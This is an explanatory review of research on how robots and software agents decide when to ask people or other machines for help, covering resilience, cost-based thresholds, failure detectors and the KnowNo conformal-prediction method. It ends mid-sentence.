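# How autonomous systems stay resilient by getting help from each other and from people

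## What resilience through cooperation means

Robots, driverless vehicles and software agents regularly meet situations they cannot handle alone, and one remedy is to let them ask for help. CoBot-2, a wheeled robot that ran errands in an office building, had no arms, so it could not press a lift button. *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2012) describes how the robot asked people at the lift to push the button, say which lift was going its way and hold the door. It then drove in by itself.

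A help request is a message in which a system asks for information, a decision, a physical action or a takeover. The helper is the person or machine that answers it. A system that can send such requests may finish work it would otherwise have to abandon, sometimes even when the problem is one its designers never considered. But it then depends on the helper's attention and judgement, and on the link that carries the message.

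### Robustness and resilience

*Beyond Robustness* (Prorok, Malencia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of research on teams of robots, distinguishes robustness from resilience, though the two words mean much the same in ordinary speech. Robustness is the ability to withstand adverse conditions, within a range the designers assumed, without changing the team's structure. Resilience is the ability to withstand or overcome shocks that no model covered, and it usually requires the team to transform itself, for instance by regrouping or adapting its behaviour.

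Staley and Scheutz's *Evaluating Task-General Resilience Mechanisms in a Multi-Robot Team Task* gives the Mars rovers as an example of robustness. Their designers expected sharp rocks to pierce the wheels, so they made wheels that still work with holes in them. The rover does not have to reorganise when a hole appears.

The usual way to make a machine dependable is to add spares, such as a second sensor or an extra robot. This works well against failures that engineers can anticipate and that affect one part at a time, but much less well against a disturbance that violates the assumptions behind the spares. If five robots use the same camera, smoke that blinds one will blind them all (a common-cause failure), and adding a sixth robot with that camera won't help. Prorok and colleagues also report a stronger claim by the control theorist John Doyle and his collaborators, that any attempt to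 maximise robustness produces fragility somewhere else. In a linear feedback loop, reducing the error over one range of frequencies raises it over another. Applying the claim to a team of robots is closer to an extrapolation, but the worry behind it is real, because connected robots depend on each other and the failure of one can spread.

The survey classifies disturbances, which it calls stressors, by whether the team has a model of them and whether they are targeted, meaning that someone with their own goal is behind them. Ordinary sensor noise is "stochastic" because its distribution is known, even though nobody can predict the next error. A disturbance outside the model is "out-of-distribution". Either kind can be targeted, though not necessarily by someone hostile. For example, a human driver competing with driverless cars for road space counts as a targeted stressor.

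Remedies differ by when the system deals with the stressor. Here x stands for the system's decisions, φ for the quantities that describe the stressor, and f for how well the system performs.

- Pre-operative methods fix φ in advance and choose x to maximise f(x | φ). A team whose designers planned for five hostile members behaves the same way whether it contains five or none. Redundancy mostly belongs here.
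- Intra-operative methods revise φ during operation and choose x along with it, maximising f(x, φ). They act only when a stressor is present.
- Post-operative methods use the record of past decisions and results to find a better φ for next time.

According to Prorok and colleagues, pre-operative methods cannot address out-of-distribution stressors. This is true by definition rather than an experimental finding, since a disturbance that the model includes is no longer out-of-distribution. Asking for help is mostly an intra-operative remedy, and it can help with such stressors because the helper brings a second model of the world. A passer-by who sees that a corridor has flooded can tell the robot, even if its software has no entry for floods. Honig and Oron-Gilad similarly argue in *Expect the Unexpected* that because unexpected robot failures are inevitable, designers should draw on the people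 and systems around the robot to handle them.

A request for help is not evidence of resilience in this sense if the system's designers foresaw the difficulty. CoBot-2's planner, for example, marks the lift beforehand as a place to stop for help.

How would one measure the property? Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, use the term "cooperative resilience" for how well a group, whether of people, machines or a mixture, deals with events that endanger its shared welfare. The term covers foreseeing such an event and getting ready for it, holding out while it lasts, recovering afterwards and changing as a result. To put a number on it, they compare a group's performance during a disruption with its performance in an undisturbed run. Let F be the ratio of the two, as areas under the curves, from the incident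 to the lowest point, and G the same ratio from the lowest point to the end of the recovery period. If the incident comes at time t, the decline lasts a and the recovery lasts b, the score is

J = (t + F·a + G·b) / (t + a + b).

In a made-up example, an incident at minute 10 is followed by a ten-minute decline with F = 0.6 and a twenty-minute recovery with G = 0.8, so J = (10 + 6 + 16) / 40 = 0.8. The formula counts the time before the incident as full performance, so moving the same incident to minute 100 raises J to about 0.94, although the group coped no better. Scores are therefore comparable only between runs with the same timing.

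Whether a group appears resilient depends on what is measured. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) uses a simulated orchard in which apples grow back only if the agents leave some on the trees. It tracks four things: each agent's consumption, the apples remaining, inequality of consumption, and how long agents go between meals. A group could restore its total harvest while some members starve, and only some of these measures would reveal it. Prorok and colleagues list measuring resilience as an open problem, which seems fair.

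### Kinds of help and kinds of helper

The engineer Terrence Fong built a robot that could ask a person questions while it navigated. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues quote two of these questions in *Coactive Design* (2014). When the robot asks "Are these rocks?", it is requesting information and still has to work out what to do with the answer, whereas when it asks "Can I drive through?", it is requesting a decision. Johnson and colleagues extend the idea to help with sensing and acting, such as holding a door open for a robot. A robot needs physical help when its body can't perform an action. For example, the guide robot in *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016) can identify which floor it is on, but it can't press the lift buttons or call the lift remotely. In a takeover, the helper does the task for the robot, as when a remote driver steers a stranded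 vehicle or a second robot finishes the first one's delivery.

These forms of help fail in different ways. A machine can check information it receives against its own sensors before acting, but it has less to check when it receives a decision. A takeover works only if the new driver or robot can quickly assess a situation without having seen it develop.

Helpers differ too:

- **A person nearby** has hands and can see the scene, but is usually untrained and owes the robot nothing. Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, conclude that robot design does not yet let untrained users manage faulty behaviour effectively.
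- **A remote operator** has training and is on duty, but sees only what the cameras and the network deliver, and may have several machines to look after.
- **A peer** is another autonomous system on the same level, neither supervisor nor subordinate. It may carry exactly the missing tool. It may also run the same software and share the same blind spot.

One system can use several sources of help. *Symbiotic Autonomy* (Veloso, 2012) describes robots that ask people for help, look up missing knowledge on the web and coordinate with other robots.

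A helper's value depends on how its abilities fit with those of the machine in trouble. Prorok and colleagues reserve the word "collaboration" for teams whose members have different, complementary abilities. The performance of such a team is a step function, becoming satisfactory only once every necessary ability is present. If opening a lift door takes an arm, adding more armless robots does not help. Prorok and colleagues use "coordination" for keeping out of each other's way, and "cooperation" for teams that achieve more than the sum of their members' separate efforts, sometimes only above a threshold size. For example, a chain of robots can relay radio messages to a base only once it is long enough to reach it.

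### The steps of a help request

Any request for help, whether to a person or another robot, involves the same steps, and all of them must succeed for the robot to benefit. The robot must notice the trouble, decide to ask, and reach a helper. The helper must understand the request and give adequate help. Then the robot must resume its task, which can be difficult. For example, if a person wrongly tells CoBot-2 that it has arrived at its floor, the robot has to discover the error after leaving the lift and plan a new route.

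Invented figures show how quickly the losses add up. Suppose a robot completes 90% of its tasks alone. When it fails, it notices with probability 0.9, reaches a helper with probability 0.8, makes the request clear with probability 0.75, and gets help that solves the problem with probability 0.9. Assume also that it always asks once it has noticed, and always resumes after a fix. The chance that a failure ends in rescue is

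0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.486,

and the overall success rate is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.486 = 0.9486, or about 94.9%. Every single step looks respectable, yet slightly more than half of the failures remain.

The same invented figures indicate where improvement would pay most:

| Step | Probability | Overall success if this step never failed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the trouble | 0.90 | 95.4% |
| Reach a helper | 0.80 | 96.1% |
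| Helper understands | 0.75 | 96.5% |
| Help solves the problem | 0.90 | 95.4% |

Perfecting the weakest step raises the robot's overall success rate the most, but still leaves it well short of 100%. Each step's probability must cover only the cases where all the earlier steps succeeded, which is easy to get wrong. For example, a helper who gives good advice 90% of the time overall may do worse on the cases the robot couldn't handle, because some of them are hard for anyone.

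Staley and Scheutz tested the noticing step, though only in simulation. Two robots repaired fuel tubes on a space station until they had fixed 18 or lost 15. A healthy pair always reached 18. The experimenters then broke one robot's repair tool and gave it no sensor that could detect the damage. When the robot kept trying to mend the same tubes, the pair repaired 7.58 on average. When it instead inferred from repeated failures that it could no longer repair anything and switched to scouting for its partner, the average rose to 9.35. The difference is statistically solid over 17 trials per condition, but it recovers at most about a sixth of the repairs lost to the broken tool. The robot that noticed the fault also switched roles, so the experiment can't be used to separate their effects.

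The multiplication above leaves out the harm that bad advice can do and the time that helpers spend. Suppose, again with invented figures, that out of 1,000 tasks the robot also asks for help in a fifth of the 900 that it would have completed anyway. Helpers now face 180 needless requests as well as the 90 genuine ones, and their help rescues about 49 tasks. If bad advice spoils one in ten of the tasks behind the needless requests, the robot loses 18 that it would have finished, and its success rate falls to about 93.1%. At a spoilage rate of 27%, asking for help gains nothing. If four in five requests reach someone and each takes two minutes, people spend more than seven hours on a net gain of roughly 31 tasks, at the one-in-ten spoilage rate. That might be well worth the time for an ambulance, but not for a robot that carries printouts.

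Zieba, Polet and colleagues (2009), in *Resilience of a human-robot system using adjustable autonomy and human-robot collaborative control*, propose measuring the share of all errors, made by either the person or the robot, that either of them corrects. This includes the person's errors that the robot catches. Unlike the simple chain, this measure accounts for the errors people make as well as the ones they correct.

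### Autonomy, supervision and teamwork

Designers give these steps more or less attention depending on what they are trying to build. If the aim is full autonomy, the machine should need nobody, and each help request marks a gap that engineers hope to close. Under supervisory control, a person assigns tasks to machines and monitors them, so the machines send their requests to that person. A designer who aims for teamwork between interdependent parties starts by asking what each side can do for the other, and what each must be able to see of the other's situation to do it. Help can then go in both directions, even when neither party strictly needs it. Johnson and colleagues call interdependence "hard" when one party lacks an ability that the task requires, and "soft" when help merely makes the work better or safer, as with a warning to watch one's step. In their experience, great teams often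 differ from good ones in how well they handle this optional help.

Zieba and colleagues define adjustable autonomy, which lies between full autonomy and full control, as a system's property of changing its level of autonomy while it operates. The operator, another system or the robot itself may make the change. An earlier definition allowed only the operator to do so. They object that this fails when the robot needs more freedom because its operator is busy elsewhere, since the robot would then depend on that same operator to grant it.

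A widely used scale of autonomy levels, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank derived from work with underwater robots in 1978, runs from 1, where the computer offers no assistance, to 10, where it decides everything and ignores the human. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) object that such a scale conflates self-sufficiency, which means managing without outside help, with self-directedness, which means freedom from outside control. A machine may be able to do an entire job unaided but start only when a person orders it to. They add that autonomy depends on the task. A car that drives itself around a competition course is fully autonomous there but could not manage a trip to buy groceries. The objection seems right for resilience, because a single number reveals little about who could step in when something breaks.

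Getting help can create new needs. In the 2014 article, Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person with a guide dog. The dog supplies navigation, but the person must now be able to direct the dog. Similarly, a robot that asks for help needs a helper who can observe its state, predict what it will do next and influence it. This dependence was soft for Fong's robot, which made the decision itself if nobody answered in time. An armless robot at a lift has to wait for help because it cannot press the button.

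## Deciding when to ask for help

Unlike the armless robot at the lift, a robot arm that has just dropped a cup can usually either try again based on its own diagnosis of what went wrong or interrupt a person for help. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) treats this as a choice between two expected costs.

### The price of a question

Suppose every cause of failure has its own repair. If the grip was too weak, the robot should squeeze harder, and if the object was too heavy, it should lift differently. The robot's diagnosis then determines which repair it tries. Pathak and Krishna count costs in retries. The right repair costs 1. A wrong one adds 10, because the robot has to carry it out, undo it and start over, which makes 11 in all. If the diagnosis is right with probability p, acting on it costs on average

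p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p.

A question costs 3, for the person's interrupted attention. The person names the right cause 80% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. In the remaining 15% the answer is useless and the robot falls back on its own diagnosis. Asking therefore costs

3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p.

The two expected costs are equal at p = 5/8.5, so the robot should ask for help when its diagnosis has less than about a 59% chance of being right. At p = 0.4, the expected cost is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. At p = 0.8, the expected cost is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking, so it should act.

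Asking helps more when p is low because it then reduces the risk of a wrong repair by more. That risk is 1 − p if the system acts and 0.2 − 0.15p if it asks. A question is equivalent to 3 retries. At p = 0.4, asking lowers the risk by 46 percentage points, which is worth 4.6 retries, more than the question uses. At p = 0.8, it lowers the risk by 12 points, which is worth only 1.2 retries, less than the question uses.

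With the other numbers fixed, the threshold is (8 − penalty for asking)/8.5. It falls from 0.82 at a penalty of 1 to 0.59 at 3 and 0.24 at 6. Above 8, the robot should never ask, even if its diagnosis is always wrong. The penalty depends on who answers, since an operator who looks after many vehicles has less attention to spare.

The decision depends just as much on the other numbers. If a wrong repair added only 3 instead of 10, the robot should never ask if asking also added 3. If the person were right 60% of the time and wrong 25% of the time, the threshold would drop from 59% to about 35%.

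Pathak and Krishna's formula is a case of the "value of information", which the decision theorist Ronald Howard described in 1966, and they don't claim to have invented it. Unlike the rule in KnowNo, an earlier system, the formula accounts for the burden of asking. KnowNo guarantees how often the right action is among the robot's candidates. Pathak and Krishna's method also differs from deferral, because the person supplies only the cause and the robot still chooses and performs the repair.

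### Whether a robot knows what went wrong

Knowing p is difficult. After a real failure the true cause is often uncertain, so Pathak and Krishna simulated a robot arm moving objects on a table and caused the failures themselves. In grasp failures, the object slipped because they had weakened the grip or made the object heavier or more slippery. In detection failures, the robot couldn't find its target because the target was hidden or missing, the light was dim, or the instruction used a name the robot did not recognize. In placement failures, the container was closed, full or out of reach.

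Pathak and Krishna then trained small classifiers to identify the cause of a failure from each sensor's data. Classifiers using force and gripper readings identified the cause of a grasp failure 99% of the time. The best of five image classifiers was right 55% of the time, compared with 35% for always guessing the most common cause. Images worked much better for detection failures, at 91%. Pathak and Krishna acknowledge that the simulator causes part of the gap on grasp failures, because it does not show grip force, weight or friction in its images. A real camera might show an arm sagging under a heavy load.

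A high score can also be misleading. An image classifier scored 99.8% on placement failures, but only about 60% from camera angles that were not in its training data. One cause of placement failures moved the container, so the classifier had learned where the container appeared in the picture.

Pathak and Krishna next tested six vision-language models, which take pictures and text and reply in text. All six are openly available and fairly small (7 to 16 billion parameters), so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems. Each model saw frames from a failed attempt and a list of possible causes, plus the option "cannot be determined". On grasp failures, always choosing the most common cause would have scored 40% on the test episodes, and no model working from images did better. On detection failures, the best model scored 42% when it had to name a cause, compared with 91% for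 the classifier.

Some of the models answered "cannot be determined" for almost every failure, which could look like caution. To check, Pathak and Krishna moved that option from the bottom of the list to the top for three of the models, on both grasp and detection failures. In three of these six combinations, the share of "cannot be determined" answers fell from between 78% and 100% to between 0% and 6%. Qwen2.5-VL then chose the second option on the list in 33 of 35 grasp episodes. The clearest exceptions were two Nvidia models, Cosmos-Reason2 and Cosmos3-Nano, which kept answering "cannot be determined" for grasp failures wherever the option was listed.

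Stated confidence was no better a guide to when to ask for help. On a scale from 0 to 100, Qwen2.5-VL gave 50 for every grasp failure. Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100 every time, even when its answer was that nobody could determine the cause. A robot that asked for help whenever this number fell below a threshold would ask either always or never. The probability that another model, Pixtral, assigned to its chosen answer was informative once the model had force data. Using that probability to decide when to ask would have captured 56% of the benefit of knowing exactly when the model was wrong.

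When Pathak and Krishna supplied the force readings as ten lines of text, four of the six models scored between 46% and 54% on grasp failures. With 35 test episodes, that is only two to five more correct answers than the 40% baseline, so the evidence is weak. But it suggests that a system could consult another sensor instead of acting immediately or asking a person. By the arithmetic above, a model that is right 32% of the time has an expected loss of 7.8 if it acts. If reading the force sensor adds a loss of 0.5 but raises accuracy to 51%, the level Qwen2.5-VL reached with images and force data together, the total expected loss falls to 6.4. Asking a person has an expected loss of 5.5 if the question itself adds 3, and 8.5 if it adds 6, so reading the sensor is the best option in the second case.

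To test whether the models ask at sensible times, Pathak and Krishna told them the penalties involved and varied the penalty for asking from 1 to 10. At an accuracy of about 32%, a model should ask when that penalty is below about 5.3 and act when it is higher. None of the models did this. Three asked after every failure at every penalty. InternVL3's rate of asking fell from 97% to 77% over the range, and Llama 3.2's stayed between 19% and 29%. Cosmos-Reason2's rate varied between 11% and 89% with the wording of the prompt but hardly changed with the penalty. At a penalty of 10, Qwen2.5-VL asked every time, and its total penalty per grasp failure was 4.6 to 6.3 retries higher than under the best fixed policy.

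Asking still helped a lot when the penalty for it was low. In the four models for which Pathak and Krishna report it, accuracy rose to between 70% and 81% on the failures where the model asked. This is roughly the accuracy of the answerer, which was a script rather than a person. The script's answer did not depend on how the model worded its question, and it named the cause in nearly the same words as the list of options. When the script gave only a hint, such as that half of the object was visible, accuracy fell from 79% to 54% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 77% to 48% for Cosmos3-Nano. The other two models lost much less. People often hint, so asking may help a real robot much less than the main experiment suggests.

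Pathak and Krishna recommend that whoever deploys a robot stage each type of failure beforehand, measure how often the diagnosis is right, and set the threshold accordingly. This seems sensible for foreseen failures, but nobody can stage a failure they have not thought of, and the measured accuracy may not apply to it.

### Noticing the trouble

Pathak and Krishna told their models that the attempt had failed. A deployed robot has to detect a failure itself, preferably early enough for someone to intervene.

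The simplest trigger is a fixed threshold. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes one for an exploring robot, which alerts its operator after moving less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds, or after 10 seconds without covering new ground. Such a rule is easy to understand and check, but it can't distinguish a robot that is about to free itself from one that never will, and it misses failures that don't involve stalling. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), checks for both erratic behaviour and steady behaviour that makes no progress. Combining detectors this way catches more failures, though in the worst case their false alarms add up.

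Uncertainty is a more general signal. Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Some of these models assign probabilities to possible movements, but these probabilities often don't spread out when the robot needs help, because learning to imitate demonstrations doesn't teach a model to predict success. *CalVLA* (2026) points out that a robot can keep issuing confident actions after missing its grasp.

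In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) examined uncertainty signals, mainly on a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. A threshold on the model's uncertainty triggered calls for help at 12% of the steps in failed runs and 3% of those in successful runs. A small classifier using uncertainty signals from the same model did better, triggering calls at 47% of the steps in failed runs and 5% in successful ones. One call is enough to bring help, so the gap between the two methods matters less than it looks. The classifier also needed an expert to label every step in its training data as needing help or not, which is slow and partly subjective.

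Using uncertainty to decide when to ask for help can nevertheless raise success rates substantially. In *Learning When to Ask for Help*, Igbinedion and Karaman (2023) used it with a navigating robot and raised success from 52% to 91%, though at a high intervention rate of 0.3. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) improved success with less help. It scores how closely a run resembles successful demonstrations at the same stage, then uses runs with known outcomes to convert the score into a probability of success. In simulation, 88.7% of 300 runs succeeded unaided. Briefly handing the least promising 10% to an expert program raised this to 94.7%, whereas choosing about as many runs at random gave 89.7%. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers chose those runs after seeing each one from start to finish, which a robot in the middle of a task can't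 do. When about 30% of runs received help, handing over at a fixed moment did slightly better than using confidence (94.0% against 92.0%).

In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), Xie, Tajwar and colleagues studied simulated robots that learned by trial and error. Some mistakes, such as knocking an object off the table, left the robots unable to continue. A classifier estimated the probability that a robot could still recover, and the robot instead used this estimate to decide when to ask for help, requesting a reset when it fell below 0.5. At each reset the helper also labelled the states the robot had passed through as reversible or irreversible. Every state after the first irreversible one is also irreversible, so the helper can find the first by binary search, repeatedly checking the midpoint of the remaining range. This takes about ten checks for 1,000 states. On two object-handling tasks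 the robots needed 80 and 124 resets, or roughly one for every 25,000 steps.

This works well in training, where a dropped object requires only a reset. It is less suited to a robot at work, because the robot asks for help only after the classifier judges that it is already stuck. Xie and colleagues add that if irreversible states first appear late in training, the classifier may make mistakes and so delay the next request. The cut-off of 0.5 also ignores how burdensome a request is.

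### When an alarm is worth acting on

Researchers usually grade failure detectors by how well they separate failed runs from successful ones. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen successful run. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On a real robot, the detector in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) scored 0.84, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 1.00, and raised false alarms in 13% of successful runs. Some failures are hard to predict, even for people. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) had people mark when they would have stepped in, and in some runs they saw nothing wrong until time ran out.

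A detector can score well even if acting on its alarms doesn't help. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether acting helps in simulation by saving the robot's state at many points in a run, then restarting from each point with different responses. One robot model failed 66 times. Only 14 of those failures included a point from which carrying on had at least an even chance of success, by a cautious estimate. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also try a scripted recovery, in which it let go of the object, backed off and tried again. Whether a robot can still recover therefore depends on what help is available. The wrong help can make matters worse. In a version of the robot with noisier movements, carrying on met that threshold in 51 of 87 failures, while the scripted recovery met it in only 41.

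Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated how many false alarms a robot can raise before monitoring does more harm than good, if every alarm leads to a reset. Their robot failed in 13.7% of runs, always by running out of time after 220 steps. One monitor, which counted how long the arm had barely moved, caught 88% of these failures, on average at step 133. Assuming that one reset is equivalent to ten typical successful runs, stopping there saved 87 steps, or about 0.09 of a reset. A false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because it threw away a run that would have succeeded. The monitor thus had to catch about 14 failures to make up for one false alarm. Since successes far outnumbered failures, it could break even only if it raised false alarms in at most 1% of successful runs. It raised them in 7%, so never intervening would have been better.

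This result depends heavily on the failures being harmless. An unattended failure in the simulation only wasted some time, so catching it helped little. If the robot might break something or injure someone, a monitor could easily be worth having even with many false alarms. How often the robot fails matters too. In a handicapped version that failed in 34% of runs, one monitor did slightly better than never intervening. Calling a person may also be less disruptive than an automatic reset, because the person can look at the robot and decide to leave it alone.

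The study also shows that a score with a perfect AUROC can be useless for deciding when to ask for help. Every failure was a timeout, so a score based only on the number of steps so far separated failures from successes perfectly.

### Learning from past interventions

A robot may be stuck in a place where its operator can't do anything useful either. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained a robot to decide when to ask from records of earlier interventions. The robot explores unfamiliar terrain, and a remote operator can guide it by placing waypoints on a map. A neural network takes in the robot's recent movements, the area it has explored, the time since its last alert and a map of nearby obstacles. From these it makes two predictions, each between 0 and 1:

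- how much progress the robot will make on its own;
- how useful an intervention would be, judged by how much new ground the robot covered after past ones.

These predictions affect the robot's choice only indirectly. Training the network to make them helps it pick out what matters in a situation. A separate output estimates the long-run reward of alerting the operator and of carrying on, and the robot takes the option with the higher estimate.

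The reward is +1 for each step in which the explored area grows and −1 for each step in which it doesn't. When the operator responds to an alert, the reward is 1 + 10/(1 + e^(−Δ)) if the robot then explores Δ more area, and −1 if it explores no more. For an unanswered alert, the reward is +1 if the robot stays stuck and −1 if it makes progress anyway.

Even a tiny gain after an intervention scores about 6, and no gain can score more than 11, so the score depends mostly on whether the help worked at all. The formula doesn't account for the operator's time, apart from the penalty for alerts that turn out useless or unnecessary. It also counts progress that the robot might have made alone as a result of the help. Jiang and colleagues checked this last point by replaying 40 simulated situations with and without an intervention. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more on average with help, so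 the help had some effect, at least in simulation.

The network learned from 134 simulated runs, supplemented by artificial operators modelled on 27 real people. Jiang and colleagues then tried it on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. Twenty people, mostly novices, each supervised the robot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with the fixed threshold described earlier and one with the learned policy. They also had to check objects the robot detected in its camera images throughout each session.

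| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed threshold | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by a successful intervention | – | 47% | 63% |
| Recovery time (seconds) | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload (questionnaire score) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot (questionnaire score) | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With the learned policy, the robot explored 14% more ground than with the fixed threshold, and its operators reported less work. Multiplying the number of alerts by their success rate gives about eight useful alerts per session for the fixed threshold and seven for the learned policy. The learned policy therefore helped mainly by interrupting people with fewer useless alerts, about four per session instead of nine.

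The evidence for the differences in area and workload is strong (p < 0.001 for both). It is weaker for the number of alerts (p = 0.042) and their success rate (p = 0.048), particularly because the study compared eight measures. Recovery time (p = 0.056), trust (p = 0.331) and people's ratings of the alerts' usefulness (p = 0.850) did not differ significantly. With only 20 participants, the study could easily have missed modest effects on any of these three.

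Much of the benefit may also not require such an elaborate policy. In simulation, Jiang and colleagues tried a simpler rule that uses the same kinds of prediction and asks for help when predicted progress is below 0.2 and the predicted usefulness of help is above 0.2. With both novice and expert operators, this rule achieved more than half of the learned policy's gain in explored area over the fixed threshold, but they did not test it on the real robot. Each participant also supervised only one robot. If several robots shared an operator, an alert from one could delay help for another, which the learned policy cannot account for.

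## Asking for help with statistical guarantees

A cost threshold works only if someone knows how often the robot's own answer is right, and a model's confidence is often a poor guide to that. Conformal prediction avoids this difficulty by turning the model's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time, even if the scores are badly off. The user sets an acceptable error rate instead of a penalty for each question.

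*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system that applies the method to robots that plan with a language model. In one example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter. The plastic one is safe to heat, but the metal one could start a fire.

### How KnowNo sets its cut-off

The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, E, for anything not listed. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and each option's score is the probability the model gives to its letter. Scoring whole sentences would work less well because a sentence's probability depends on its length.

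The cut-off comes from N calibration cases in which a person has marked the right option. The "nonconformity score" of each case is 1 minus the model's score for the right option, so it is high when the model gave that option little credit. For an error target ε, the cut-off q̂ is the k-th smallest of these N numbers, where

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. In a new case, KnowNo keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q̂. If exactly one survives, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

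As an invented example, suppose there are 19 calibration cases and the error target is 10%, so k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest nonconformity score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a confidence score of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the options score 0.55, 0.35, 0.07 and 0.03, two remain and the robot asks for help. If they score 0.75, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03, only one remains and the robot acts on it.

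The 90% comes from counting ranks. If the new case arises in the same way as the 19 old ones, its nonconformity score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 when all the scores are sorted from lowest to highest. The right option is excluded only if its score ranks 19th or 20th, which has a chance of 2 in 20. This holds even if the language model is bad, but a bad model gives right options low confidence scores, which raises q̂, keeps more options and makes the robot ask for help more often.

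The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the researchers might have drawn. A set of only 19 cases has about an 8% chance of leaving the robot with a true rate below 80%. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and adjusted the cut-off so that the promised rate would hold with 99% probability for the set they actually drew. Labelling 400 cases took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks.

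If a robot keeps the right option 90% of the time at each step of a ten-step task, and the misses are independent, it keeps the right option at all ten steps only about 35% of the time. The steps also aren't separate cases, because each action changes what the robot sees next. KnowNo therefore treats the whole task as one case and gives it the score of its worst step. If KnowNo keeps the right option at the worst step, it keeps it at all the others, so the error target applies to the complete plan.

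### Success rates and help rates

In simulation, a robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls according to instructions that were vague about the object, the number or the position. The target success rate was 85%, and each kind of vagueness had 200 trials. KnowNo's success rate stayed closest to the target overall.

Ren and colleagues also tested real robots. One sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, only some of which it knew. Another handled objects in an office kitchen. They compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options in order of score until their total score passes a set level. They tuned that level in simulation so both methods would plan equally well, so the comparison mainly shows how often each one asks for help.

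| | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Food sorting, simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Food sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | – |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | – |

Asking for help nearly doubled the success rate in food sorting, but the robot asked at least once in 92% of the trials. The researchers made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, so a robot with clearer instructions might ask much less. In the kitchen, KnowNo chose the right plan often enough to meet its target. It completed only 76% of the tasks, though, because the robot sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan, a kind of failure the guarantee does not cover.

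Ren and colleagues also ran the kitchen planning, without the robot, on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that tended to favour options D and E whatever they contained. The system still met the target, with 87% of plans correct, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

### What the guarantee leaves out

KnowNo guarantees that, over new cases drawn in the same way as the calibration cases, the robot will end up with the right plan at least as often as the target requires. This is an average, so it is a poor guide to any given case. A robot could meet a 90% target by being right every time in the easy 80% of cases and half the time in the rest. It may also be confidently wrong, in which case only the wrong option remains and the robot doesn't ask for help.

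The guarantee also requires a person who always picks the right option when it is on the list. If a helper answered one in ten of the kitchen questions wrongly, the share of correct plans could fall from 87% to about 80%. If nobody answers, the robot has no plan to carry out. The method also doesn't account for how serious an error would be. At a given target, KnowNo counts putting a block on the wrong side of a bowl the same as putting a metal bowl in the microwave, unless someone calibrates the two kinds of task separately.

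Later work has addressed some of these gaps. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Its system samples ten possible movements, predicts the result of each, and describes those results in words. A vision-language model scores the descriptions along with "none of the above". If only one movement passes the cut-off, the robot performs it. If several options pass, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks the person to take over the controls and learns from the correction.

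Yuan and colleagues calibrated this with 80 cases and a target of 85%. When the instructions were ambiguous, asking for clarification raised success by 15 percentage points over a similar system that never asked, a difference of only 3 successes in 20 trials. In a cup-moving task, people controlled the robot for about 6% of the steps with the new system, compared with 10% when they decided when to step in and 16% when disagreement between several copies of the control model triggered requests for help. This comparison slightly favors the new system because each spoken clarification counted as a single step. The guarantee assumes that the predicted results are accurate, which is hardest to ensure in unfamiliar situations.

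Others have tried to reduce the number of questions. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, trained a small language model with a penalty whenever a wrong option survived alongside the right one. In a grid world with keys, balls and boxes, and with a 95% target, the model asked at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training. It completed about half of its missions without any help, up from 41%. How often it asked depended heavily on the target:

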